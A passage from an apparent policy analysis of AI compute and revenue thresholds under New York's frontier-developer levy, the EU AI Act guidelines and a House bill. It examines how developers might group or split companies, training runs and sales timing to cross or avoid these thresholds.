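The table below gives the likely result for five structures. The control column uses New York's wording, and the last column uses the British test as the tribunal read it in 2006.

| Structure | Ownership above 50% | Control | Economic links |
|---|---|---|---|
| A subsidiary trains and its parent sells | Together | Together | Together |
| A joint venture with two equal owners | Separate, unless one has an option to buy more | Depends on who runs it | Depends on finance and management |
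| A lab with a large minority investor that is also its cloud supplier | Separate | Separate, unless the investor can direct the lab | Probably separate without common management |
| A spin-off that licenses its former parent's model | Separate if shareholders are dispersed | Separate, unless one person or a contract controls both | Possibly together |
| A majority-owned foreign company that trains for a US seller | Probably together | Together | Together |

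Alphabet is an example of the first structure. Its Google DeepMind division trains the Gemini models, and Google sells them through its apps and cloud service. Because New York counts affiliates' revenue, a group can't avoid the revenue threshold by moving its researchers into a company with no sales.

SoftBank and OpenAI set up SB OAI Japan in 2025 as an equally owned joint venture to sell AI services to Japanese companies. It doesn't train frontier models, so it would owe nothing itself. But a similar venture that did train them could be hard to classify. If each partner can block the other's decisions, neither can direct the venture alone, so both could deny that it is their affiliate. New York might argue that partners who run a company together are acting in concert.

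Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after the restructuring in October 2025, supplied it with computing power and had rights to use its models until 2032. An ownership test would treat the two companies as separate, and so would a control test, unless Microsoft could direct OpenAI's management through its contracts. OpenAI's own revenue is far above New York's $500 million threshold, so counting the two together would not change whether it is over. It would matter for a lab with $50 million in revenue and a similar partner.

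A spin-off could remove the most revenue from the count. Suppose a developer trains a frontier model and gives its sales business to its shareholders as a new company. The new company sells $900 million of access to the model and pays 40% of that to the developer as a licence fee. The developer's revenue is now $360 million, below New York's $500 million threshold. The new company's revenue is above the threshold, but it hasn't trained a model, so it isn't a frontier developer. Neither company is liable, although customers pay as much for the model as before.

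For this to work, the developer would have to give up real control of the seller. If the founders still held most of the votes in both companies, or if the licence let the developer set the seller's prices and products, New York could treat the two as affiliates. But a truly independent seller could switch to a rival's model, which would be a serious commercial risk for the developer's owners. Few would accept that risk to save $2 million a year, though they might to avoid the much larger Sanders tax.

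Moving training abroad doesn't help a group under New York's law. The law applies to any frontier model developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it doesn't limit revenue to sales in New York or the United States. If a sister company in Singapore trains a model and a US company sells it in New York, the Singapore company is the developer and the group's worldwide revenue counts. The state may struggle to collect from a company with no assets in New York. But the daily penalty for failing to file can fall on "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model", so the office could try to penalise the US seller. The law never defines "large frontier model", and the seller would surely dispute what it means.

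The Sanders draft is less clear about foreign companies. Section 1563 excludes some of them from a group, but section 52 doesn't cite the subsection that excludes them. Foreign affiliates therefore probably count towards the $200 million, and the draft would be safer if it said so.

No grouping rule can reach an independent research lab that spends heavily and sells nothing. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without releasing a product. If it trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, it would still fall below New York's revenue threshold, since it has no affiliates whose sales could count. If Alphabet owned the same lab, the lab would be a large frontier developer from its first such training run. A threshold based on spending would treat the two cases more alike.

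### Why equal shares reward mergers

A fee with equal shares also lets companies that are already over the threshold save money by merging. In the earlier example, six developers split a $12 million bill and pay $2 million each. If two of them merge, the five remaining companies owe $2.4 million each. The merged company pays $1.6 million less than the $4 million its two parts paid before, and the other four make up the difference by paying $400,000 more each. With a total cost C and n payers before the merger, the saving is 2C/n − C/(n − 1).

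A split raises the company's bill if both halves stay liable. Seven developers would owe about $1.71 million each, so the two halves would pay $3.43 million instead of $2 million. If the fee were a fixed $2 million per developer, rather than a share of a fixed total, the split would double the bill to $4 million. Equal shares discourage a split unless it takes at least one half below the threshold.

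New York's levy could give a group that already owns two laboratories a reason to merge them. The state counts affiliates' revenue when it decides whether a developer is large, but it assesses each "large frontier developer", and the law doesn't state that a group pays only once. If two subsidiaries have each trained a frontier model, the group could owe two equal shares. It could avoid one of them by merging the subsidiaries, which requires little more than paperwork. Rival laboratories would not merge for this reason, because the saving of $1.6 million might not even cover their legal fees.

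Moving the researchers would not be enough, because the old subsidiary would remain a frontier developer until the group dissolved it or merged it into the other. A merger would also replace two safety frameworks and two sets of quarterly summaries with one of each, and those savings might be worth more than the fee.

Companies can have good reasons for such a merger. Google combined its Brain research team with DeepMind in April 2023, long before New York passed its law. But a regulator has no reason to encourage such mergers through the fee. Two subsidiaries may have different models, staff and security problems, so supervising them may cost as much after a merger as before.

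New York could remove the double charge within groups by treating affiliates as one payer, but unrelated developers would still gain from merging as long as each payer owes an equal share. Dividing the cost in proportion to revenue solves both problems. If total revenue is $500 billion, two developers with $20 billion each owe $480,000 apiece, and they would owe the same total of $960,000 if they merged. The office would have to count only each subsidiary's own revenue, though, because counting the whole group's revenue for each of two subsidiaries would charge the group twice.

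### Start-ups with powerful investors

A broad grouping rule can catch independent companies. Suppose a start-up has $30 million in revenue and has trained one model above 10^26 operations. A technology company with $300 billion in revenue owns 30% of the start-up and rents it computing power. If the law counts them together, the start-up becomes a large frontier developer. If the levy is divided equally and each developer's share is $2 million, the start-up would pay almost 7% of its revenue. It would also have to meet all the heavier duties.

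Broad tests can also create absurd groups. Amazon and Google both own minority stakes in Anthropic and supply it with computing power. If such links were enough to form a group, Amazon and Google would each be grouped with Anthropic, and arguably with each other, although they compete in cloud computing and AI.

The start-up may not be able to find out whether it is liable. To apply the House bill's monthly test, it would need to know how much its affiliates spend on AI development. A parent company can order its subsidiary to hand over those figures, but a start-up can't demand them from a minority investor, which may also be a competitor.

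These arguments are strong against grouping companies by economic links alone but much weaker against a control test, under which an investor with 30% of the shares and no power over management isn't an affiliate. Large investors often accept stakes without control. In June 2025, for example, Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in the data company Scale AI.

The cost to a start-up would also be small relative to its spending on training. At the rental prices used earlier, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $220 million, so a $2 million fee would add less than 1%. A start-up that can raise that much money is small only in its sales. If New York divided its costs among developers in proportion to their own revenue, the start-up in the example would owe about $720 a year, even if its investor's revenue had put it over the threshold.

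The duties would still apply in full, so a start-up needs a way to prove its independence. The office could presume control when one investor holds a large stake in a start-up and also provides most of its computing power, but let the start-up rebut this with its shareholder agreements and board minutes. A start-up that chooses its own managers and decides when to release its models should be able to rebut the presumption quickly. If the investor can dismiss the chief executive or veto a release, it is reasonable to count the investor and the start-up together, however small the start-up's sales.

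## When several training runs count as one

A developer can split its computing work as well as its business. If New York's law measured each training run separately, a developer could stay below the threshold of 10^26 operations by dividing the same work into several smaller runs.

A training run is a period of computation in which a developer feeds data through a model and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine the model's output. The developer periodically saves the weights in a file called a checkpoint and can resume training from it an hour or a year later. Large runs also stop and restart often because chips fail, so there is no natural point at which one run ends and another begins.

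Suppose a developer trains a base model with 7 × 10^25 operations and later continues training it with another 5 × 10^25. Each run is below 10^26, but together they total 1.2 × 10^26. At the rental prices used earlier, the runs cost about $154 million and $110 million, which together equal the cost of one run of the combined size. Restarting a finished model may waste some computation, but the result should be nearly as good as that of a single run.

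If a levy counted each training run separately, splitting a run would cost a developer far less than shrinking it. On the earlier assumptions, a developer that shrinks a planned run of 10^27 operations to a tenth of its size ends up about $3.1 billion worse off. It could instead do all the planned training in eleven runs and lose almost nothing.

A developer could split training into several runs to keep each one below a threshold. Lawmakers have mostly avoided this by counting cumulative training compute, meaning all the operations that go into one model across every stage of its training. It is hard to decide which operations to count when a developer enlarges a model, merges it with another or starts from someone else's work.

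### Later training under New York's law

Under the text printed by the New York State Senate, a model's total training compute includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specialised set of data. In the example, the developer's total is 1.2 × 10^26, so it has trained a frontier model. If the developer planned the continuation from the start, the law covers it as soon as the first run begins. The House bill also counts the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that "the developer" applies.

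An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would apparently have counted fine-tuning only if the starting model had already passed 10^26 operations (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*). The base model in the example had not, so the continued training would not have counted. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

#### When another firm trained the base

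Suppose instead that Firm A trains the base model with 7 × 10^25 operations and publishes the weights, and Firm B downloads them and trains them further with another 5 × 10^25. The result is probably a frontier model under New York's law, because the definition counts the original run without specifying who carried it out. But a frontier developer is a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. Neither firm has done so alone, so the law, read literally, covers the model but neither firm, even if Firm B has $10 billion in revenue.

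New York could argue that Firm B's total includes the base, since the definition of a frontier developer refers back to the definition of a frontier model. If an open base model had passed 10^26 operations, that reading would make everyone who fine-tuned a copy a frontier developer. Few of them would have the revenue to owe the charge, but all would have to report safety incidents. The group could be large. Pistillo and Villalobos mention that Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models at the end of 2024.

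The same wording may also leave a gap within a corporate group. New York adds affiliates' revenue together, but its definition of a frontier developer doesn't mention their computation. If one subsidiary trains the base model and a sister company continues the training, each can stay below 10^26 operations. The state's best argument is that the two are "acting in concert" and so count as one person. That surely describes two subsidiaries that pass a model between them under a single plan. It would also describe two independent firms that planned the work together, but not a firm that only downloads a public model.

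### The EU's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act charges developers no fee, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain much more detailed counting rules than New York's law. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk.

The guidelines treat a model as starting with its large pre-training run, the main run that gives it general abilities. Any later work on it by the provider, or by a contractor on the provider's behalf, belongs to the same model, even after release. A new product name doesn't reset the count. Providers should estimate the total before the large run starts and, if the estimate is below the threshold, keep monitoring it for as long as the model is in use.

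An independent firm that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new model only if its changes are significant. The guidelines' main indicator is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. In the example, Firm B adds 71% of the base model's compute, so it would become a provider. If it added 2 × 10^25 operations, or 29%, it normally would not.

Firm B may not know how much computation went into the base model. If it can't estimate the amount, the guidelines set the limit for its modification at a third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a base model with systemic risk. If the base model took 7 × 10^25 operations, the ordinary limit would be about 2.3 × 10^25, seven times as high. Modifiers therefore have a reason to ask for the figure.

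The one-third test never applies to a model's original provider. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that the final guidelines make this explicit, unlike the draft.

The rule still has a gap near the line. Suppose Firm A trains a base model with 9 × 10^24 operations and Firm B adds 2.5 × 10^24, or 28% more. The finished model has used 1.15 × 10^25 operations, which is above the line. But Firm A's own model is below it, and Firm B hasn't changed the model enough to count as a provider. With a single modifier, a model could reach almost 1.33 × 10^25 operations this way.

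The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. New York's office can recommend changes to the law, but it can't add a model that used too few operations.

#### Merged models

Developers sometimes train several versions of a model separately and then combine them, for example by averaging their weights. The guidelines count the computation used to produce all the weights that go into the result. Combining two versions that took 6 × 10^24 operations each therefore gives a model that counts as 1.2 × 10^25 operations. The guidelines apply the same rule to a model that starts from existing weights, so a developer that enlarges a small model must count the small model's training too.

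New York's text is less clear about merging, because it refers to "the original training run", as if every model had only one. But the total "shall include" the listed items, which suggests that the list isn't complete. The office could clarify this with a rule.

A rule that combines training runs would have to avoid counting the same work twice. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 5 × 10^25 operations, continues it in four parallel branches of 10^25 each and averages the results. Counting the base model once gives a total of 9 × 10^25, just under New York's threshold. Adding up the full history of each branch gives 2.4 × 10^26, because it includes the base model four times.

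Even a correct count of compute can overstate what a merged model can do. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) note in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, that merging two models adds up their compute but doesn't increase their capabilities in proportion. Merging parallel branches is already standard practice at some companies, and they warn that a compute threshold may discourage such useful techniques. This is a fair objection to compute as a measure of danger, but a rule that counted only one of the parts would let developers keep any model under the threshold by training it in pieces.

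#### Status and enforcement

The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A provider that crosses the threshold and fails to notify the Commission within two weeks risks such a fine. The EU also amended the Act in 2026 to postpone its rules on high-risk AI systems (Mayer Brown, 2026), but those are separate from the rules on general-purpose models.

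Counting all later work on a model as part of that model can also benefit a developer. Providers of models released in the EU before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the guidelines apply this deadline to the model's whole life. A company that keeps training an old model therefore gets more time than one that trains a new model. The advantage is temporary, but New York could create a permanent one if it exempted existing models.

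### A developer's own open releases

Suppose the developer in the first example publishes its base model for anyone to download, then trains the public copy further. It could argue that it was using a free resource, as any other firm might. This argument fails under New York's law, which counts what a developer does to a "preceding foundation model" whether or not that model is public. It also fails under the EU guidelines, which treat the original provider's later work as part of the same model.

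It would be more persuasive under the scheme proposed by Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, which exempts open resources. They offer seven principles for legislators and regulators:

1. Count all the computation and technical costs that lead to the final system.
2. Exclude what went into existing resources that are openly available.
3. Exclude work whose only purpose is to reduce risks to society.
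4. Accept reasonable estimates.
5. Require itemised reports that others can audit.
6. Set independent lines for cost and compute, so that crossing either is enough.
7. Update the lines and counting rules regularly.

Casper and colleagues exempt open resources partly because records for them are often poor and anyone can use them without effort. They recognise that a developer could publish a half-finished model just to remove it from the count. They therefore suggest that regulators might still count anything the developer itself released shortly before it began the new model, for example within six months.

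If the developer publishes its base in January and starts the continuation in May, the total under that rule is 1.2 × 10^26. If it waits until August to start, the total is 5 × 10^25. A developer that sells access to its models would lose a lot by publishing the base, because rivals could use it for free. A developer that publishes its models anyway would only have to delay the continuation.

The time limit seems unnecessary because a developer has records of its own spending. New York counts a developer's own earlier models, however old, which is simpler and means the developer can't avoid the count by waiting for a cutoff date to pass.

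Casper and colleagues also define a developer to include several legal entities in a formal partnership. If Firm A and Firm B agree that one will publish a base model and the other will continue training it, they count as one developer with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The definition doesn't cover firms that cooperate without a formal agreement, though New York's wording could.

#### How wide the count should be

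The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, published narrower guidance in 2024. According to Casper and colleagues, the Forum would leave out the computation used to train a "teacher" model when the final model learns from its outputs, a technique called distillation. They also criticise recommendations in the Forum's guidance and the Commission's draft, including counting only end-to-end training and excluding discarded branches. If a developer spent 8 × 10^25 operations on the final training and 3 × 10^25 on preparing data and on abandoned branches, counting only the final training would put it below New York's threshold, while counting everything would put it above.

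The Commission's final guidelines fall between the two. They count the computation used to generate private training data, even data the developer later throws away. They exclude failed experiments, tests of the finished model and the training of a teacher model. Distillation therefore remains a gap in the EU's count, as does the extra computation a model can use each time it answers a question.

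The exemption for safety work is harder to judge. A developer that has used 9.9 × 10^25 operations would cross New York's threshold if it used another 2 × 10^24 to teach its model to refuse dangerous requests. Casper and colleagues would exempt that training if it didn't also make the model more capable, and would require the developer to justify that claim. But companies could describe ordinary improvements as safety work, and regulators would have to assess each case. Few developers will ever be that close to the threshold, so New York's simpler rule probably does little harm.

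The table below shows which computation each approach includes. The EU column does not account for the EU's threshold being a tenth of New York's.

| Case | New York | EU guidelines | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer continues its own model | Both runs | Both runs | Both runs |
| A developer enlarges its own model | Both stages, if the change is material | Both stages | Both stages |
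| A developer merges two parts it trained separately | Probably both, but unclear | Both parts | Both parts |
| A developer builds on its own open release | Both runs | Both runs | Both runs if the release was recent; otherwise only the later one |
| A developer builds on an unrelated firm's open model | Both for the model, but probably only its own run for the developer | Both, if it adds more than a third | Only its own run |

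### What power regulators learned from a one-mile rule

US energy regulators faced a similar problem with small power plants. A 1978 law generally requires utilities to buy electricity from renewable plants of up to 80 megawatts. The owner of a 160-megawatt wind farm could qualify by calling it two plants, so the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) needed a rule for when neighbouring plants count as one.

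For decades, FERC counted plants as one if they used the same energy source, had the same or affiliated owners and stood within one mile of each other. It treated plants more than a mile apart as separate. The rule was easy to apply but also easy to plan around. Utilities complained that developers were dividing large projects into plants just over a mile apart.

FERC changed the rule in 2020 with its Order No. 872. Affiliated plants within one mile of each other still count as one, and those ten miles or more apart are always separate. FERC presumes that plants between those distances are separate, but a utility or other challenger can present evidence that they are one project, such as shared grid connections, permits, financing and construction dates. Owners must list affiliated plants less than ten miles away when they certify their own.

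A six-month limit on counting open releases would have the same weakness as the old one-mile limit, because a developer would know exactly how long to wait. The revised rule is a better guide for models that pass between firms. A regulator could always combine runs on the same weights by the same developer or its affiliates. It could always treat a firm's work as separate if the firm downloaded a public model and had no other dealings with the original developer. Between these cases, it could presume that the runs were separate unless evidence of shared staff, private data, payments or joint planning showed otherwise.

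The comparison with wind farms has limits. Anyone can measure the distance between two wind farms on a map, and a utility that must buy their power has a strong reason to object. A rival AI company usually can't see where a model's weights came from, and under New York's fee it might save only $400,000 by finding out.

### Small additions and enlarged models

Regulators may not want to count every minor adjustment to a model. Pistillo and Villalobos suggested ignoring fine-tuning until it uses more than 15% of the original training compute, whether in one step or several. They wrote about President Biden's reporting order, since revoked, but the rule would work with any compute threshold.

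They derived the figure from a published scaling law, a formula that relates a model's training compute to its loss, or error in predicting text. In their version, the loss is proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.15. Repeated measurements of the loss vary by about 1%, so they took a fall of 2% as the smallest improvement that is clearly more than chance. To achieve it, a developer must multiply its compute by 0.98^(−1/0.15), or about 1.144, which they rounded up to a 15% increase.

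The formula describes models trained from scratch, so it is weak evidence about fine-tuning. An improvement just large enough to measure is also a poor guide to whether a model has become more dangerous. Erben and colleagues cite a small model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 45% to 68% after extra training that used about 2% of its original compute. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves mention a technique that greatly improved some results with 1% or less.

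The 15% rule would also create a jump in the official total. If a base model used 9 × 10^25 operations and its developer added 1.3 × 10^25, or 14.4% of the base, the official total would stay at 9 × 10^25. Adding 1.4 × 10^25, or 15.6%, would raise it to 1.04 × 10^26. Developers would therefore have a reason to stop just short of 15%, as well as just short of the levy's size threshold.

New York avoids this by counting a developer's own fine-tuning from the first operation. The burden should be small, since a company that trains a model on such a scale has to budget for its chips anyway. An allowance makes more sense for outside firms, and the EU uses one for them. The EU's allowance of a third is more generous than 15%, but neither figure is based on good evidence about when a modified model becomes a different one.

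#### Savings that no count captures

A developer can also enlarge a model by adding untrained parameters and training the bigger version. The larger model learns faster because part of it has already been trained. If training the small model took 4 × 10^25 operations and training the enlarged one took another 7 × 10^25, a cumulative count gives 1.1 × 10^26, which puts the developer above New York's threshold.

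But the developer may need less computation in total. Pistillo and Villalobos collected studies in which enlarging a model saved between 20% and 76% of the compute needed to train an equally good one from scratch. At a saving of 50%, an enlarged model that used 5 × 10^25 operations would be as capable as one trained from scratch with 10^26. They therefore propose a lower threshold for enlarged models, at 5 × 10^25 or even 2 × 10^25.

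The estimates are too weak to support a legal line. These studies mostly used small language models such as BERT-Base, which has about 110 million parameters, and the 76% saving came from an image model. Savings also varied, from 39% to 45% for BERT-Base in two of the studies and from 22% to 60% across GPT models. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the experiments behind their figures weren't designed to measure such savings.

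A separate threshold for enlarged models would also require regulators to decide whether each model counted as enlarged, and developers whose models were near 5 × 10^25 operations would have a reason to dispute the decision. If more efficient methods make the general threshold too high, lawmakers would do better to lower it for everyone or to let the regulator designate capable models below it, as the EU does.

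### Checking what developers declare

A counting rule is of little use if nobody can check the numbers. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers report two estimates of their training compute. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their running time and actual speed. For an ordinary large language model that uses all its parameters in each calculation, the parameter method multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens (words or word fragments), and then by six.

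Suppose a developer trains a one-trillion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, running 50,000 H100 chips for 75 days at 40% of their peak speed. The hardware method gives about 1.28 × 10^26 operations, while the parameter method gives 9 × 10^25. The estimates fall on opposite sides of New York's threshold, although the developer has hidden nothing.

A difference of this size is normal. Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates and found that the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They propose using the geometric mean of the two estimates, which is the square root of their product. In the example, it is about 1.07 × 10^26, so the developer would be above the threshold. Without such a rule, the developer could choose whichever method gave the lower total.

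The EU guidelines let providers choose how to estimate their compute, as long as they judge the estimate accurate to within 30%. A provider that reports 9 × 10^24 operations could have used up to 1.17 × 10^25 without exceeding the permitted error. Providers must document their assumptions, but the Commission would find it difficult to prove that an estimate slightly below the threshold was dishonest. A geometric mean would leave less room for choice but require more paperwork.

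When two estimates differ by much more than usual, the regulator has a reason to investigate. It could compare a developer's declaration with cloud provider records showing how many chips the developer used and for how long. Erben and colleagues caution that regulators may need new legal powers to obtain such records, and that cloud companies may resist because of their duties to customers. Work spread over several providers is also harder for any one of them to see.

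Finding a run that nobody has declared is harder still. Erben and colleagues discuss four methods:

- Cloud companies could have to identify customers that rent large amounts of computing power, much as banks identify theirs.
- Regulators could keep a register of large computing clusters and their owners.
- They could look for models that perform unusually well for their declared compute.
- Employees could have legal protection when they report violations.

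A register of computing clusters would show which companies could cross the threshold, but not which ones have. A cluster of 50,000 H100 chips can perform 10^26 operations in about two months at 40% of peak speed, but its owner may be using it to serve customers. A model's unusually good performance isn't proof either, because better data or a more efficient training method can also improve performance. Registers and performance comparisons are most useful for deciding which companies to examine first.

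Chip records also can't show that two runs produced one model. To establish that, a regulator needs to know which weights each run started from. New York's law doesn't list training compute among the required contents of a disclosure statement, but it lets the office add to the list. The office could ask for each model's total compute, how the developer estimated it and which earlier model, if any, the developer started from. That would be a short version of the itemised report that Casper and colleagues recommend.

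The penalty for false information in a disclosure statement is only $1,000 a day until it is corrected, so it might not deter a developer much. Employees may be a better safeguard, because many engineers would know that a new model had started from an old checkpoint, and any of them could tell the state.

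## Delaying the crossing and spreading gains over time

Staging lets a developer delay crossing a threshold. It could postpone sales until after the date when the law measures revenue, or pause a training run just below the compute threshold and resume it later. It could also release a series of small updates instead of one new model, or use a strong model inside the company for months before selling it. Postponing sales or pausing a run can delay a charge. Small updates and in-house use mostly affect reporting duties, because New York's charge applies to anyone who develops or operates a frontier model, even if the model is never released.

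### Postponing sales past 31 December

New York measures revenue once a year, so briefly delaying some sales in late December can save a developer a full year's charge. A developer on course for $520 million could move $30 million of December sales to January, end the year at $490 million and owe nothing for the next year. The postponed sales count towards that year's total, so a growing company avoids one year's charge and starts paying the year after.

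Receiving $30 million one month late costs about $200,000 in interest at 8% a year. If a tenth of the customers buy from a rival instead, a developer with a 20% margin loses another $600,000 in profit. The total, about $800,000, is still less than the hypothetical $2 million fee.

But few developers will end a year close enough to the threshold to get back under it by postponing sales. If a developer doubles its revenue every year and can postpone at most 5% of a year's sales, it has only about a 7% chance of being able to do this in the first year its revenue would exceed $500 million.

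The law doesn't define "gross revenues". Under ordinary US accounting rules, a subscription becomes revenue as the company provides the service, so a developer could not delay revenue by sending the invoice in January and would have to start the service later. If the state accepted cash receipts as the measure, late billing would be enough, so the office should define the term in a rule.

The first year that counts is 2026, and EconoTimes reported that large developers must register by 1 January 2027. A company close to $500 million may therefore have to decide whether it qualifies as large before its 2026 accounts are final.

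### One revenue path under two look-back periods

The bill in the U.S. House of Representatives looks back over 36 months instead of one calendar year, and it tests revenue and AI development spending on the first day of every month.

The table shows an invented company, founded in January 2027, that grows quickly and then loses its customers. Its monthly revenue and spending are constant within each year, and it trains its first model above 10^26 operations in 2028. The last column shows what would apply if Congress had passed the bill and its one-year starting period were over.

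| Year | Revenue | AI development spending | New York's charge | House bill's large tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $30 million | $180 million | No | No |
| 2028 | $120 million | $600 million | No | No |
| 2029 | $600 million | $960 million | No | From 1 April |
| 2030 | $720 million | $480 million | Yes | Yes |
| 2031 | $300 million | $240 million | Yes | Yes |
| 2032 | $120 million | $120 million | No | Until 31 October |

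Under the House bill, the company passes $50 million in revenue early in 2028, but its spending doesn't reach $1 billion until March 2029. It therefore qualifies on 1 April and has 90 days to register and pay. It remains in the tier for 43 months, until enough of the heavy 2029 spending has dropped out of the window.

New York charges the company for only two years. The company owes nothing in 2029, when it earns $600 million, but is still liable in 2031, after its revenue has fallen by more than half.

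A developer gains much less by postponing sales under the monthly test. Moving sales from December to January lowers the 36-month total on only one test date, 1 January. By 1 February both months are inside the window, and the total is what it would have been without the move. Paying suppliers late doesn't help, because the bill counts spending that a developer has "paid or incurred".

For a growing developer, the frequency of the test matters more than the length of the period. If New York looked at the previous twelve months on the first of every month, a steadily growing company would become liable about six months sooner on average. A longer period could delay liability if the law used an average. When revenue doubles every year, the three-year average is 58% of the latest year's figure, so a company would be earning about $860 million a year by the time its average reached $500 million.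 The House bill avoids this by comparing a 36-month total with a low threshold.

According to CryptoSlate's *Crypto Law Profile*, New York's Department of Financial Services measures the size of cryptocurrency firms partly by the average of their quarter-end balances, and bills them in four estimated instalments with a final correction. Averaging would add little for revenue, which already builds up over the whole year. Instalments could be useful for the compute threshold, because the department could charge a developer for half a year if it crosses the threshold in July.

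### Pausing a training run

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue plans a run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations, its first above the compute line. It pauses at 9.9 × 10^25 in November and resumes in February. The earlier operations still count towards the model's total, so the pause can only delay the crossing.

In New York, a company can't delay its obligations by crossing the compute threshold later in a training run. The text printed by the New York State Senate defines a frontier developer to include anyone who has "initiated the training of" a frontier model and "intends to use" more than 10^26 operations on it. A company is therefore a frontier developer from the first day of the run, and if its revenue is already above $500 million, it has to register and pay before the run starts.

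The test depends on what the developer plans at each moment. A developer's board could approve 9.9 × 10^25 operations in the autumn and consider an extension in the spring. If the developer had honestly not decided on the extension, it would not yet intend to cross the threshold. A developer that planned 1.5 × 10^26 operations and gave up at 8 × 10^25 has neither crossed the threshold nor still intends to, so it would probably stop being a frontier developer, unless an earlier model had already made it one.

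A developer's plans for a training run leave evidence, because it has to reserve chips and prepare data for the whole run. Many training programs also shrink the adjustments to the weights on a schedule that depends on the planned length, so the settings of a paused run may show that the developer meant to continue. Some schedules don't need a fixed end, and in those cases the settings are weak evidence of what the developer planned.

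The House bill includes the phrase "initiated the training of" but not "intends to use", and it defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A developer could argue that an unfinished model below that total isn't a frontier model yet. But that reading would make the word "initiated" redundant, so a court might instead count runs that the developer plans to take past 10^26 operations. Congress could remove the doubt by adding "intends to use", as New York did.

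The bill may also fail to count training that resumes after a pause. It counts the original run and later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification", but it defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model. Resuming the main training stage is not obviously any of these. The best answer is that a resumed run is still the original run, which is easier to argue after a three-month pause than after a two-year one.

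### Small updates and models kept in-house

Releasing small updates does not directly affect whether a developer crosses the revenue threshold, and New York counts the computation used for them from the first operation. But small updates can let a developer avoid the report it must publish with each new model or "substantially modified version" of an old one.

New York largely lets companies decide what "substantially modified" means. A large developer's safety framework must explain how the developer decides when a change is big enough to require disclosure. The House bill gives examples, such as adding a new feature or releasing a model's weights, and requires a Commerce Department official to write criteria within 180 days. The bill's definition concerns changes in deployment, so an update that made a model much more capable but left the product unchanged might not qualify, unless the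 regulator treated it as a new model.

The size of an update is a poor guide to its effect. Epoch AI, writing with a policy team at Google DeepMind, compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which it believes OpenAI built by training GPT-4o further in reasoning. The extra training probably took less than 10% of the original compute, but the score on hard science questions rose from 48% to 77%. Part of the gain came from letting the model generate more reasoning before it answered.

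A developer could also divide a large gain into small updates. If twelve monthly updates each raised a model's score on a biology test by two points, the developer could call each one minor, although the model had gained 24 points in a year. A regulator could prevent this by requiring developers to compare each update with the last version they reported on, not the previous month's. Avoiding a report saves a developer little anyway, because New York accepts the model card, a description that developers commonly publish with a release, if it contains the required information.

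In-house use avoids the same report. New York defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, and it excludes access given mainly for development or evaluation. Most duties don't depend on deployment:

| Duty in New York | Who has it | Does it wait for release? |
|---|---|---|
| Registration and the charge | Large developers | No |
| Published safety framework | Large developers | No |
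| Regular summaries of risks from internal use | Large developers | No |
| Report on a new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | Yes |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | No |

The charge applies even before a developer releases a model, because the enacted section, New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), covers developing a model as well as deploying it. The House bill has a similar rule, and its outside verifiers would also have to examine very large developers' internal use.

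Holding a model back therefore reduces a developer's charge only if the lost sales keep its revenue under the threshold. If the developer expected $300 million in revenue from the model this year, avoiding a $2 million fee would cost it $60 million in profit at a 20% margin. A laboratory with ample investor funding might keep a model in-house anyway to speed up its own research, and would then owe nothing even though it hadn't tried to avoid the charge.

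### What a delay saves and what it costs

Suppose a late release sets a developer's growth back by the length of the delay. If the developer expects to earn $1 billion next year and doubles its revenue every year, each day of delay costs it about $1.9 million in sales, or $380,000 in profit at a 20% margin. A delay that saved one $2 million fee would pay for itself only if it lasted no more than five days. Waiting a full year would cost $100 million in profit.

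That is only next year's loss, and a developer that stayed behind its competitors would keep losing sales. But older models still bring in new customers, and if only half of the growth depends on the new release, the limit is ten days instead of five. If the fee and duties together cost $50 million a year, the limit under the first calculation would be more than four months. Staging a release would therefore be a serious option only if they cost far more than anyone has estimated.

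The price of a given level of benchmark performance also falls quickly, by a factor of five to ten a year according to *The Price of Progress* (2025). At that rate, a model released one month late competes with equally good models that have become 13% to 17% cheaper, and a three-month delay raises that to 33% to 44%.

Leads among frontier models are short and narrow. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first on its capabilities index in mid-September 2026 with a score of 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Two months later, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed a test of their successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2. A laboratory that had held back a leading model from September to November could have been a version behind by the time it released it. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* also forecast that frontier capabilities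 would become widely available in less than a year, which leaves little time to earn money from a lead.

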